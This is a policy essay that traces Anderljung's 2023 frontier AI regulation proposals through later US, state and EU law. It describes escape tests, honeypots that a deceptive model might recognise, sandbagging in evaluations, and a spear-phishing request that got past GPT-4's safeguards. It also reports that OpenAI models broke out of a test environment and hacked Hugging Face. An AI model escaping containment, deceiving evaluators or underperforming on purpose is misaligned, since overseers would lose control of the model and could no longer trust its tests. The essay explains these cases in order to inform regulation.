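# Markus Anderljung's 2023 Proposals for Regulating Frontier AI and What Became of Them

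## What Anderljung proposed in 2023 and which models it covered

Frontier AI regulation means proposals and laws aimed at the most capable general-purpose AI models. A few companies train these models at great expense, and many other firms build products on them. The frontier approach sets rules for a model and its developer before anyone knows what people will do with the model, whereas most earlier AI policy set rules for particular uses, such as hiring or policing. Markus Anderljung helped develop this approach in 2023, when he was head of policy at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. He had spent much of the previous year on secondment to the UK Cabinet Office, advising on Britain's approach to regulating AI.

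Anderljung set out the proposals in a paper and a podcast interview. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), published on 6 July 2023, described the problem and a possible regulatory regime. Four days later 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, released a long interview in which Luisa Rodriguez asked Anderljung about the same topics. His main request to governments was "having proper regulation of frontier AI models", above all for the next generation of models and perhaps the one after.

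Anderljung's interview with Rodriguez differs from the paper in several ways. He speaks of 26 authors, but the paper lists 24, from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, universities, think tanks and a law firm. According to a note on its first page, authorship doesn't imply agreement with every claim or the backing of an author's employer, so the company names are weak evidence of what the companies wanted. Anderljung told Rodriguez that he would be adding views of his own that some co-authors rejected. The clearest difference is on licensing, meaning a duty to get government permission before training or releasing a model. Anderljung called it his guess at the ideal regime, while the paper presents it as one option among several, and only for the riskiest activities.

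### Why act before a model is in use

Anderljung expected a large share of the risk from AI to come from a small number of systems, because most other products would be built from them. He also expected ordinary regulation to miss that risk, since lawmakers tend to write rules for a particular use in a particular sector. He and his co-authors gave three reasons why such rules would come too late.

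One problem is that a model's capabilities are hard to predict. Developers can forecast how much more training will reduce a model's error on its training task, which for a language model is predicting the next piece of text. They are much worse at forecasting which practical skills the model will gain as a result. Anderljung's example was that language models fail badly at multiplying three-digit numbers until they reach some larger scale, when they quite suddenly succeed. Some capabilities are discovered only after release, as when users found that telling a model to reason step by step made it markedly better at many problems.

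The evidence for sudden jumps in capability was already in dispute. Critics held that the jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for steady progress until the answer is exactly right. Anderljung and colleagues replied that all-or-nothing results are often the ones that matter (a self-driving car either crashes or doesn't), and that nobody knows beforehand which smoother measure would give warning of a jump. That reply seems good enough for regulation, because regulators need a forecast, which a smooth curve drawn afterwards doesn't provide.

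The second reason is that developers cannot reliably stop a released model from doing harm. A colleague of Anderljung's got GPT-4 to draft a spear-phishing email (a scam message tailored to one target) aimed at a particular politician. He supplied some background on the politician and told the model that he was a cybersecurity researcher studying such attacks. This example shows the problem better than the better-known "jailbreaks", trick prompts that bypass a model's restrictions, because developers can patch a trick prompt but cannot tell from the text of a request like his whether it came from a genuine researcher.

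The third problem is proliferation. Anderljung estimated that freely downloadable models were roughly two years behind the best ones. He expected people to try to steal the models that weren't freely available, and cited the hackers, Russian as he recalled, who had obtained President Obama's schedule. That example shows only that well-guarded data can be stolen, and he knew of no stolen AI model at the time. The paper gives a closer example from February 2023, when Meta offered researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, the learned numbers that make the model work. Within a week, users had posted the weights on several websites.

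The argument depends on the three problems occurring together. Suppose a company tests a model, adds safeguards and publishes the weights, and months later somebody finds a dangerous ability that the tests missed. The company cannot recall the copies, and rules on use will not restrain the criminals who hold them. A regulator could restrict only the dangerous capabilities if they were predictable, or wait for trouble and order a withdrawal if release were reversible. Since neither condition is met, the checks have to come before release. Weights can also be stolen from a company that has released nothing, so Anderljung and his co-authors wanted rules on development as well as on use.

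"Frontier AI Regulation" proposes a regime with three building blocks. The first is a process for writing safety standards, the practices a developer should follow, such as testing for dangerous capabilities and letting outsiders check the results. The second is regulatory visibility, meaning a government's knowledge of what frontier developers are building and what risks it carries, which it can get through disclosure rules, audits and protection for whistleblowers. The third is a way to secure compliance, ranging from voluntary certification through fines to licences. Anderljung thought self-regulation would help but would fail under competitive pressure. "Frontier AI Regulation" says governments could start on standards and visibility at once, but it attaches more conditions to enforcement because premature rules might entrench bad practices. Anderljung shared that worry. He would have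 introduced such a regime immediately if that were the only chance, but if it were guaranteed to start a year later, he leaned towards waiting, without much confidence.

### Drawing the line at 10^26

The proposals apply only to frontier models, which Anderljung and colleagues define as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. The dangerous capabilities they list include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control. A foundation model is one that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. The definition therefore excludes narrow systems, even alarming ones such as a drug-discovery program that researchers had used to generate about 40,000 candidate toxic molecules. Someone who builds a tool for that purpose knows what it is for, and Anderljung and colleagues thought more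 targeted laws could deal with it.

The awkward word in the definition is "could". In the authors' judgement no model deployed in 2023 yet had such capabilities, and nobody had a rigorous way to tell whether a planned one would. Yet a developer needs to know before training starts whether the rules apply. Hence the appeal of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. A common approximation for language models is

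training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text,

where parameters are the model's adjustable numbers and a token is a word or part of a word. A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of text comes to about 10^26 FLOP. A developer can do this sum from its plans.

In the interview Anderljung gave "at least" 10^26 as the paper's number, and mentioned data and algorithms as further signs of a frontier model. The paper was more tentative. It offered 10^26 as an example of a possible threshold, because a training run of that size would probably exceed every run to that date and cost nearly $100 million or more in computing alone. It also raised the possibility of exempting every model below that threshold, so that small and academic developers could be sure the rules didn't apply to them. Anderljung and his co-authors said that their definition was too imprecise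 for regulation and that they had no definite recommendation. Some of them preferred to drop the reference to danger and cover any development that pushes the frontier, such as any model with more training compute than those already deployed.

According to the paper's appendix, a compute threshold is simple and objective, it tracks the breadth of a model's abilities, and a developer who can afford that much compute can probably afford to comply. But compute is only an input. Better algorithms and cleaner data get more ability out of the same number of operations, so models trained just under a fixed threshold become more capable, and more likely to be dangerous, each year. Tools and clever prompting also add ability after training without adding to the training compute. A developer could also publish a model just under the threshold, and someone else could train it past that point. *Frontier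 AI Regulation* suggested lowering the threshold by formula as algorithms improve, much as lawmakers index sums of money to inflation, and setting some minimum rules for openly released models with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold compute.

When Rodriguez raised the falling cost of compute, Anderljung conceded that it would be a big challenge. But he argued that for many harms, relative capability matters most, because defenders with the newest models can handle attackers with older ones. He said biological weapons were an exception, because an old model that is capable enough to help an attacker would remain dangerous.

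### How legislators used the number

Less than four months after the paper, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 adopted the figure as the threshold above which developers had to report to the government. California's legislature followed in 2024 with SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. According to the text in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024), the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. The cost condition would have come to matter more than the compute condition, because as computing gets cheaper, a run of 10^26 operations eventually costs less than $100 million and is no longer covered. The bill indexed its dollar amounts to inflation but had no formula for adjusting the compute figure, which a state agency could have reset from 2027.

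California's next attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), keeps the 10^26 threshold but replaces the cost condition with a second tier. Most of the heavier duties fall only on a "large frontier developer", one whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act, as legislators first passed it, applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). The governor signed an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, that replaced the spending test with California's revenue test. The definitions in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now match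 California's almost word for word. Illinois also adopted the 10^26 threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the same revenue figure for its upper tier.

The European Union set its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP of training compute. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model above that threshold is presumed to be a "model with systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models. The developer can contest this, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its number of users. In the American state laws, the threshold is part of the definition, so a model below it is not a frontier model.

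| Measure | Date | Status in December 2026 | Coverage test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US) | 30 October 2023 | Not in force; President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 | More than 10^26 operations; more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data |
| SB 1047 (California) | Passed August 2024 | Never became law; veto on 29 September 2024 | More than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in compute; or fine-tuning of such a model with at least 3×10^25 operations and over $10 million |
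| AI Act (EU) | In force 1 August 2024 | In force; duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025 | Presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP; the Commission can designate other models |
| SB 53 (California) | Signed 29 September 2025 | In force since 1 January 2026 | More than 10^26 operations, later training included; further duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Signed 19 December 2025; amendment signed 27 March 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Same as SB 53, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
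| SB 315 (Illinois) | Signed 6 July 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; many duties begin in 2028 | Same compute and revenue figures as SB 53 |

### How well the compute test has held up

The compute threshold works well as legal drafting, because three states have settled on the same figure and a company can work out in advance whether its next model will exceed it. It has become a less reliable measure of capability, much as the paper's appendix predicted. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model whose scores in mathematics and programming came close to those of OpenAI's o1, then among the best available. R1's base model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the approximation above, that took about 3.3×10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. This does not make R1 dangerous,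 but it shows that a model can come close to the frontier while staying well below both thresholds. Models like R1 also get part of their ability from extra computation when they answer a question, which a count of training operations leaves out.

Legislators have closed some of the loopholes. The California and New York definitions count compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through rewards for good answers, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by ending the first training run early and doing the rest later. It is less clear whether the definitions cover a company that adds a little training to someone else's frontier model. SB 1047 had a separate threshold for that case. SB 53 does not, and because it defines a frontier developer by the compute that the developer itself has used or intends to use, a company that makes only light modifications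 is probably not covered. New York's RAISE Act of 2025 also covered certain models made by distillation, the training of a smaller model on a frontier model's outputs, but the amended definition does not.

Other gaps were deliberate. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded that SB 53's sponsors, to meet opponents' concerns, had excluded foundation models below the compute threshold, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and removed a power for the Attorney General to make adjustments by regulation. In the act's findings, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and that more legislation may then be needed. Because of the revenue threshold, a company that has raised billions from investors but sold little could train the largest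 model in the world and still not count as a large frontier developer. This is odd for a law meant to address danger, but understandable given its drafters' concern about burdening start-ups.

None of the three state laws has a threshold that falls over time. SB 53 instead requires a yearly review. By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations on whether to update the definitions, which only the legislature can act on. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that a definition covers them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. In 2023 Anderljung and his co-authors listed the first two as advantages of a compute threshold. A test of what a finished model can do would not meet the first criterion, because nobody can run it before training.

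## Licensing, and who can stop a model

Anderljung preferred a regime in which a company would need a government licence to be a frontier developer, probably another for each training run, and another to deploy each finished model, whether through its own service or by publishing the weights. He told 80,000 Hours that he was less sure about the licence for training runs. The regulator's caseload would be small, since by his count companies were deploying fewer than a dozen frontier systems a year.

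He modeled the licensing procedure on aviation. A company with a new airliner sends the Federal Aviation Administration a mass of documents to show that the design meets the requirements, and the agency can bring in independent experts before it decides. An AI developer would likewise submit its risk assessments and its tests for dangerous capabilities, and the regulator would grant or refuse a license. He modeled later supervision on banking, where supervisors can demand almost any document and post staff inside some of the largest banks to sit in on meetings. He also floated a limit on how many times larger a developer's new model could be than the last one shown to be safe.

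Anderljung also mentioned drug approval, which is a weaker comparison. Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that scientists can test a drug as a single compound with a known formula. A model's behaviour changes with fine-tuning, what users type and the systems it connects to, so a deployment licence would cover a product that keeps changing after approval.

Anderljung and colleagues asked for less in their joint paper. They thought licensing would overburden the developers of 2023's models, and would be justified later only if other kinds of enforcement looked inadequate. But they explained why a licence for deployment alone might come too late. A model could be stolen before it is deployed, or its developer could use it heavily inside the company without ever releasing it. A development licence could require security against theft and a risk assessment before each training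 run.

Before any strict enforcement, Anderljung and his co-authors wanted governments to invest in standards and tests, find a way to keep the requirements current, and hire enough experts to avoid depending on the companies' own. They also wanted to keep the burden on small developers low, with subsidies if necessary. The lack of good tests was probably the most serious obstacle in 2023, because a regulator with no agreed test for a dangerous capability has little basis for refusing a licence.

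### Catching unlicensed training

Anderljung expected the leading companies to comply because they are few and well known. He worried more about unlicensed developers and suggested several ways to find them. Cloud providers would check that anyone buying more than a certain amount of computing power either held a licence or was doing work that didn't require one. Businesses would report which models they used, so that a regulator could trace a model of unknown origin. Licensed developers would also watermark each model by training it repeatedly on an odd sentence. In his example, the model learns to complete "Markus Anderljung is" by saying that he is a leprechaun from Wales. An investigator could try the same words on a suspicious model, and if it didn't give the leprechaun answer, that would suggest it was unlicensed.

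Only the cloud check can catch a developer before the model exists, but it misses any company or state with its own data centres, because no provider is there to check it. Tracing works only on models in open use. A watermark identifies the model but not the person running it, so a stolen copy of a licensed model would pass. Anderljung assumed that some developers would get past these checks and that each generation's abilities would eventually become common. Licensing would keep the newest models under control long enough for society to prepare for everyone having them.

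His case therefore depends a good deal on how long that takes. In 2023 he guessed that the two-year lag of open, freely downloadable models might grow a little, but it shrank. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open models trailed the frontier by about three months on average, and in late 2026 the best of them, which are Chinese, are still only some months behind. A few months may be enough to patch important software with the help of the newest model, but it is far too short to build defences against a new pathogen.

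### Critics on both sides

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, gave feedback on the paper and became one of its sharpest critics. In his July 2023 essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, he argued that a general-purpose model is more like a computer than a weapon, and that governments should regulate what people do with it. He wrote that licensing would leave full access to the strongest models with a few companies and governments, while everyone else got a restricted version or nothing. He considered this concentration of power a serious danger in itself.

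Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, had criticised the idea a month earlier in *Licensing Is Neither Feasible nor Effective for Addressing AI Risks*. They argued that the falling cost of training would make a licensing rule impossible to enforce against those who ignored it. They also argued that licensing would concentrate the market, and that if most products ran on a few models, one security flaw could affect all of them. The rise of open models since then supports their point about enforcement, at least for a licence that binds only one country's developers.

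Anderljung said that critics who warned of regulatory capture, where an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it, had to show more than that rules favour established firms. They had to show that the firms could bend the rules so far that society would be better off with no rules. He gave the example of American boards that set electricity prices, which filled up with people from the industry until reformers noticed and changed or dissolved them. His remedies included waiting periods for staff who move between regulator and industry, a process open to outsiders, and enforcement by several agencies, since many regulators would be harder to capture than one.

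These remedies don't resolve Howard's objection. Even an honest, well-staffed regulator would still decide who may hold a very powerful technology, and most people would be excluded. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that regulation can strengthen incumbents and said its designers should actively fight this. Subsidies for small developers would reduce the cost of complying, but they wouldn't help someone who wants to study or modify a frontier model without becoming a licensed company.

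Other readers thought the proposals much too weak. In an online discussion just after publication, one critic who feared human extinction complained that the paper was half-hearted about licensing and relied on fines and public shaming, when a single violation might be fatal. The co-author Justin Bullock agreed that the tools were not ambitious and said the aim had been to find points of broad agreement. Anderljung replied that the world would need "the more intense versions" of what the paper proposed, including approval before deployment and ideally before particularly risky training runs. He said that papers with many authors tend to make weaker recommendations, but that a broad coalition was worth it. His reply suggests that the paper was cautious about licensing partly because 24 people had to agree to sign it.

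Anderljung's main fear about premature rules was that requirements that made sense in 2023 would prove too weak for later risks. He returned to the problem in *From Principles to Rules* (2024), written with Jonas Schuett and other colleagues. They recommended that governments start with broad principles, supervise companies closely, and write more specific rules as good practice became clearer. That approach needs an expert regulator even more than licensing does, because the regulator has to judge whether a company has followed a vague principle.

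### SB 1047 had duties but no licence

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024. Early versions would have set up a Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology. The division would have issued guidance and received yearly compliance certificates, which developers would have signed under penalty of perjury. It could not have refused anyone permission to train or release a model, though opponents often described the bill as a licensing scheme.

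In August the Assembly Appropriations Committee removed the division and the perjury penalty. It also replaced "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause critical harm with the lower legal standard of "reasonable care", and narrowed the Attorney General's power to seek penalties before any harm occurred. The bill still included a Board of Frontier Models, which had no authority over individual models. The legislature passed the bill at the end of the month.

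As passed, SB 1047 required a developer to take several steps before training a model, including writing a safety protocol, protecting the model against theft and building the means to shut it down completely. Before release, the developer itself had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and hold the model back if it judged the risk unreasonable. If the Attorney General disagreed, he could sue, and a court could then order the company to stop. In a provision close to Anderljung's cloud check, the bill also required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

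If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat, the Attorney General could seek damages plus a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, or up to 30% for later violations. For a model whose compute cost $300 million, the penalty for a first violation could not exceed $30 million, a risk that a company competing for a market worth billions might well accept.

Anderljung had discussed this kind of enforcement in 2023. He liked liability, the duty to compensate people one has harmed, because it spreads decisions over many courts, and an industry would struggle to capture them all. But he thought it was far from enough. Compensation comes after the harm, and no company can pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth. SB 1047 went somewhat beyond liability, since its duties began before training, but no official would have checked and approved a model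 before release. Anderljung does not seem to have taken a public position on the bill.

Anderljung's forecast of how companies would react was fairly accurate. He expected important parts of the industry to ask for regulation, and noted that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind already had. His "cynical take" was that companies fight a rule until they think it is coming, then embrace it and try to shape the details. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, arguing that the federal government should handle the matter. Google and Meta also opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes in July, got many of them, and then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported the bill even though it was likely to cover his company xAI, which the cynical take does not explain.

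Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected in his veto message that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions, and that it applied strict standards even to a large model's basic functions. His complaint about size has some force, because compute is an imperfect measure of danger. But he preferred rules that depend on the setting, which is close to the approach that Anderljung and his co-authors thought would come too late.

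### One training run under three regimes

Suppose a company plans to spend $300 million on compute for a training run of 3×10^26 FLOP and to sell the model in California and Europe. The run would use three times the American compute threshold and thirty times the European one.

| Stage | Anderljung's preferred regime | SB 1047 as passed | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Regulator licenses the developer, and probably the run | No approval; developer secures the model, writes a safety protocol and builds a shutdown | No approval; developer notifies the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the run will pass 10^25 FLOP |
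| Before release | Regulator licenses the deployment | No approval; developer must hold the model back if the risk is unreasonable | No approval; developer must assess and reduce systemic risks |
| After release | Regulator can revoke the licence | Attorney General can ask a court to intervene | Commission can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model |

Only Anderljung's regime requires an official's approval. If it included his limit on jumps in scale, approval would also depend on the size of the company's previous model. To train a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a company whose last approved model took 10^26 would need approval for a threefold increase, but a newcomer whose largest model took 10^24 would need approval for a 300-fold increase, which the regulator might refuse.

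The European Commission has the strongest powers of any authority in the other two regimes. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and tell the developer to reduce a serious risk or take the model off the European market. A developer that disobeys faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers' duties began in August 2025, but developers of models already on the market at that point have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. A recall works well for a model that runs on the company's own servers, but not for one whose weights the company has published.

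The Act applies to models placed on the European market, wherever the developer trains them. Anderljung favoured this design in 2023 because a company can easily move a training run to another country but would be reluctant to give up a large market.

### Washington's substitutes for a licence

The American federal government has no licensing law for frontier models, but in 2026 it began to influence their release. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The law firm Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* describes the order's voluntary review, in which a developer gives the government up to 30 days to assess a new model before trusted partners receive it. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. The government decides which models the review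 covers through a classified process, and the order expressly forbids turning the review into a mandatory licence.

That same month the Commerce Department showed that it could stop a model without one. It put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later in June. In July, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the administration had started deciding which organisations could use the newest models, and had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. A White House official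 denied that the government approves releases.

The White House finalised a framework for the reviews in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a de facto licensing system. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, also calls it that in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. The arrangement resembles licensing in that the government looks at a model before release. It differs from Anderljung's licence, which would rest on known requirements, and a company that met them could expect approval. Because the framework is secret, neither the public nor a new competitor can tell what a model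 must do to pass.

The secrecy also makes capture a concern again. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the big developers had read the rules while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. That is nearly the opposite of Anderljung's main safeguard against capture, an open process watched by outsiders. Open models fall outside the framework, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), so it does not cover the Chinese models that have narrowed the gap.

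Congress has considered more formal powers. On 23 July 2026 Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a House bill requiring the most powerful models to have a "kill switch". Roll Call reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. Companies would face penalties of up to $2 million a day for lacking the switch and $20 million a day for disobeying an order. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One of the models was unreleased, so a deployment licence would not yet have applied to it, which supports the paper's argument for supervising development as well as deployment.

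In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, adds that a company could challenge such a decision in federal court, and that developers would have a duty of care to design against catastrophic risks. The commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Aides, a lobbyist and another person close to the talks described these terms, but the senators had published no text. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by 29 September.

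The proposal closest to Anderljung's, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, came at the start of December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that it would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and one Republican, has no general licence but shares more details with Anderljung's proposal. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, much as bank supervisors work inside banks, and have them test models even before internal use. The commerce secretary could block a release, and the department's AI testing centre could limit how fast a developer's models grow in capability. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most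 of the draft's other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Both proposals, like the revised FRONTIER Act in the House, would let the government block dangerous models, but Congress has passed none of the three.

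## Safety standards and outside checks

Anderljung and colleagues proposed four safety standards that would give a regulator grounds for refusing a licence. A developer should assess a model's risks before release, let outsiders check the assessment, use the results to decide how to deploy the model, and repeat the assessment as new information arrives. The co-authors thought all four also suited ordinary foundation models, because hardly any standards specific to frontier models existed in 2023.

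### Testing for danger and control

A risk assessment covers a model's dangerous capabilities, such as helping to design a biochemical weapon, and how reliably the model does what its user or developer intends. Anderljung and his co-authors wanted models tested both during and after training, since a model can become dangerous, and worth stealing, before it is finished. They counted a capability as dangerous only if access to the model significantly raised the risk of harm. A model that only repeats weapon instructions anyone can find adds little to that risk.

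In the 80,000 Hours interview, Anderljung described a test of whether a model could escape. Testers tell the model which server holds its weights and ask it to plan how to copy itself to another one. They then let it attempt the plan step by step while a person supervises. A failed attempt is only modest evidence of safety, because the model might have succeeded with a better prompt or an extra tool. Anderljung compared the method to Karl Popper's account of science, because testers try hard to refute the claim that the model can't do something and trust the claim a little more each time they fail to refute it.

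Anderljung thought control would be harder to test than capability. One method is a honeypot, a staged chance to misbehave, such as a fake command that appears to copy the model. But a deceptive model that recognises the trap will behave well until the test is over. Anderljung conceded that outwitting models would get harder as they improved, and hoped that studying their internal workings would help.

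Because testing can itself cause harm, Anderljung suggested leaving out the last step of a dangerous task, for example by sending a test phishing email with a harmless attachment. This precaution works only if the model stays within the test, and OpenAI's models did not when they hacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

Anderljung wanted external scrutiny, meaning testing or auditing by people outside the company, partly because finding hidden capabilities takes creativity and many kinds of expertise. He also thought the decisions were too important for a developer to make alone. By his account, about 50 outsiders had spent six months testing GPT-4. He called this testing "pretty good" but expected it to be "woefully inadequate" for later models. In the joint paper, he and his co-authors asked for expert testers with realistic access and enough time and money, who could also check updates before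 they went live. The testers would publish their results or send them to a regulator. The co-authors warned that a shallow audit could give false assurance.

Later in 2023, Anderljung and other colleagues expanded this list in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, adding that scrutiny should be independent of the developer, proportionate to the risk, and done by people who actively look for problems. It is hard to make scrutiny independent while developers choose who does it.

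### Four levels of risk

Tests make nobody safer unless the results affect the release. *Frontier AI Regulation* offers a scale that links the two.

| Assessed risk | The paper's example | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that can answer elementary-school biology questions and some high-school ones | Release it with no extra restrictions under frontier rules |
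| No severe risk found, but notable uncertainty | An assistant that reads and combines scientific literature as well as a person but has no new insights | Keep the weights from high-risk parties and monitor closely, perhaps for 12 months |
| Some severe risks, but some safe uses | An assistant that helps create vaccines but, without strong safeguards, could also predict pathogens that evade them | Release it with safeguards such as identity checks on users and limits on fine-tuning |
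| Severe risks that the developer can't confidently reduce | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | Don't release it; protect it from theft and consider deleting it |

Anderljung expected most frontier models to be fit for release with safeguards. The paper's examples are easy to sort because each includes a description of what the model can do. A real developer has incomplete test results and a commercial reason to interpret them favorably, so applying the scale reliably depends heavily on the outside check.

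The developer would also repeat a lighter version of the assessment regularly, for example every three months, and before any large update. If the model turned out to be riskier than expected, the developer would tighten the safeguards or withdraw it. A developer can do this only while it controls every copy of the model, so the co-authors advised against publishing weights until doing so seemed safe enough.

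### The limit on scaling

Anderljung and his co-authors listed a further practice for frontier models alone: avoiding large jumps in capability. A standard could cap a new model's training compute at some multiple of the compute used for the largest model "known to be safe", with an adjustment for better algorithms. Suppose the multiple is 10, the largest safe model took 10^26 FLOP, and algorithms have since become twice as efficient. The next model could then use at most

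10 × 10^26 ÷ 2 = 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

When Anderljung spoke to Rodriguez, he had in mind 100-fold or 1,000-fold jumps, after which nobody could say what to expect.

No US state or EU law has adopted such a cap, and SB 1047 didn't contain one. The EU's Code of Practice comes closest. It lets a developer choose amounts of training compute at which it will run extra tests, but the developer may continue training afterward. In Congress, the draft SAFE AI Act would limit growth in capability, but it has not become law. One difficulty with any such cap is the phrase "known to be safe", because no test in 2023 could prove that a model was safe.

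### A government's standard and a company's promise

Anderljung explained standards with the example of frozen food. The law requires the food to be safe, and technical experts work out how cold it must be kept. Under California's SB 53, each AI company covered by the law sets its own safety standards, must publish them, and risks a fine if it doesn't meet them.

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, was closer to a government standard, though a vague one. Developers would have written their own safety protocols, but they would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent their models from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A company that fully followed a weak protocol could still have lost in court, because the court would have asked what a careful developer would do. From 2026, developers would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance, publish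 a redacted report and give the Attorney General the full one on request.

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish and follow a safety framework explaining how it assesses and limits severe risks. The law lists the subjects the framework must cover, including how the company sets capability thresholds, decides on deployment, uses outside assessors and protects its model weights. The company chooses its own approach to each subject, and can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The penalty for a violation can reach $1 million. The law does not impose a general duty of care or require audits. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

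The law is still better than a purely voluntary promise, which a company can drop with only some embarrassment. But it gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep the framework modest, because the company can be fined for breaking each ambitious commitment it adds.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, combines the two approaches. The AI Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to test it and reduce the risks, and the Code details one way to do so. Anderljung helped write the Code. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* names him as a vice-chair of Working Group 4, which dealt with developers' internal governance and was one of three groups behind the Safety and Security chapter. The final text, the Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, contains all four of the 2023 standards. It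 isn't a statement of his own views, because the chapter went through several rounds of comment from companies, civil society and independent experts.

| 2023 standard | What a signatory commits to | Main exception or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | State-of-the-art tests for at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation | The developer chooses the tests |
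| External scrutiny | Tests by qualified independent evaluators before release, and free access for outside evaluators afterwards | Not required for a model similar to one already accepted as safe; the tests before release also lapse if the developer searches and finds nobody qualified |
| Deployment tied to risk | Measurable risk tiers, and no going ahead unless the risks are acceptable | The developer defines the tiers and what counts as acceptable |
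| Reassessment | Monitoring after release, and an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months | No six-monthly update if the model hasn't changed or a more capable one is due within a month |

The Code is far more specific about testing than the 2023 paper. Evaluators must try to get as much out of a model as a realistic attacker could, and must guard against a model that deliberately underperforms. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most tests. It calls for a report based on a full assessment every six months, whereas the paper suggested a light check every three months.

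The exceptions to outside testing are more worrying. A developer that advertises for evaluators for 20 business days and appoints none can go ahead without them if it allows for the extra uncertainty. A model released before the Code was published can also serve as a safe reference for later models without having gone through the Code's assessment, unless there is reason to think it unsafe.

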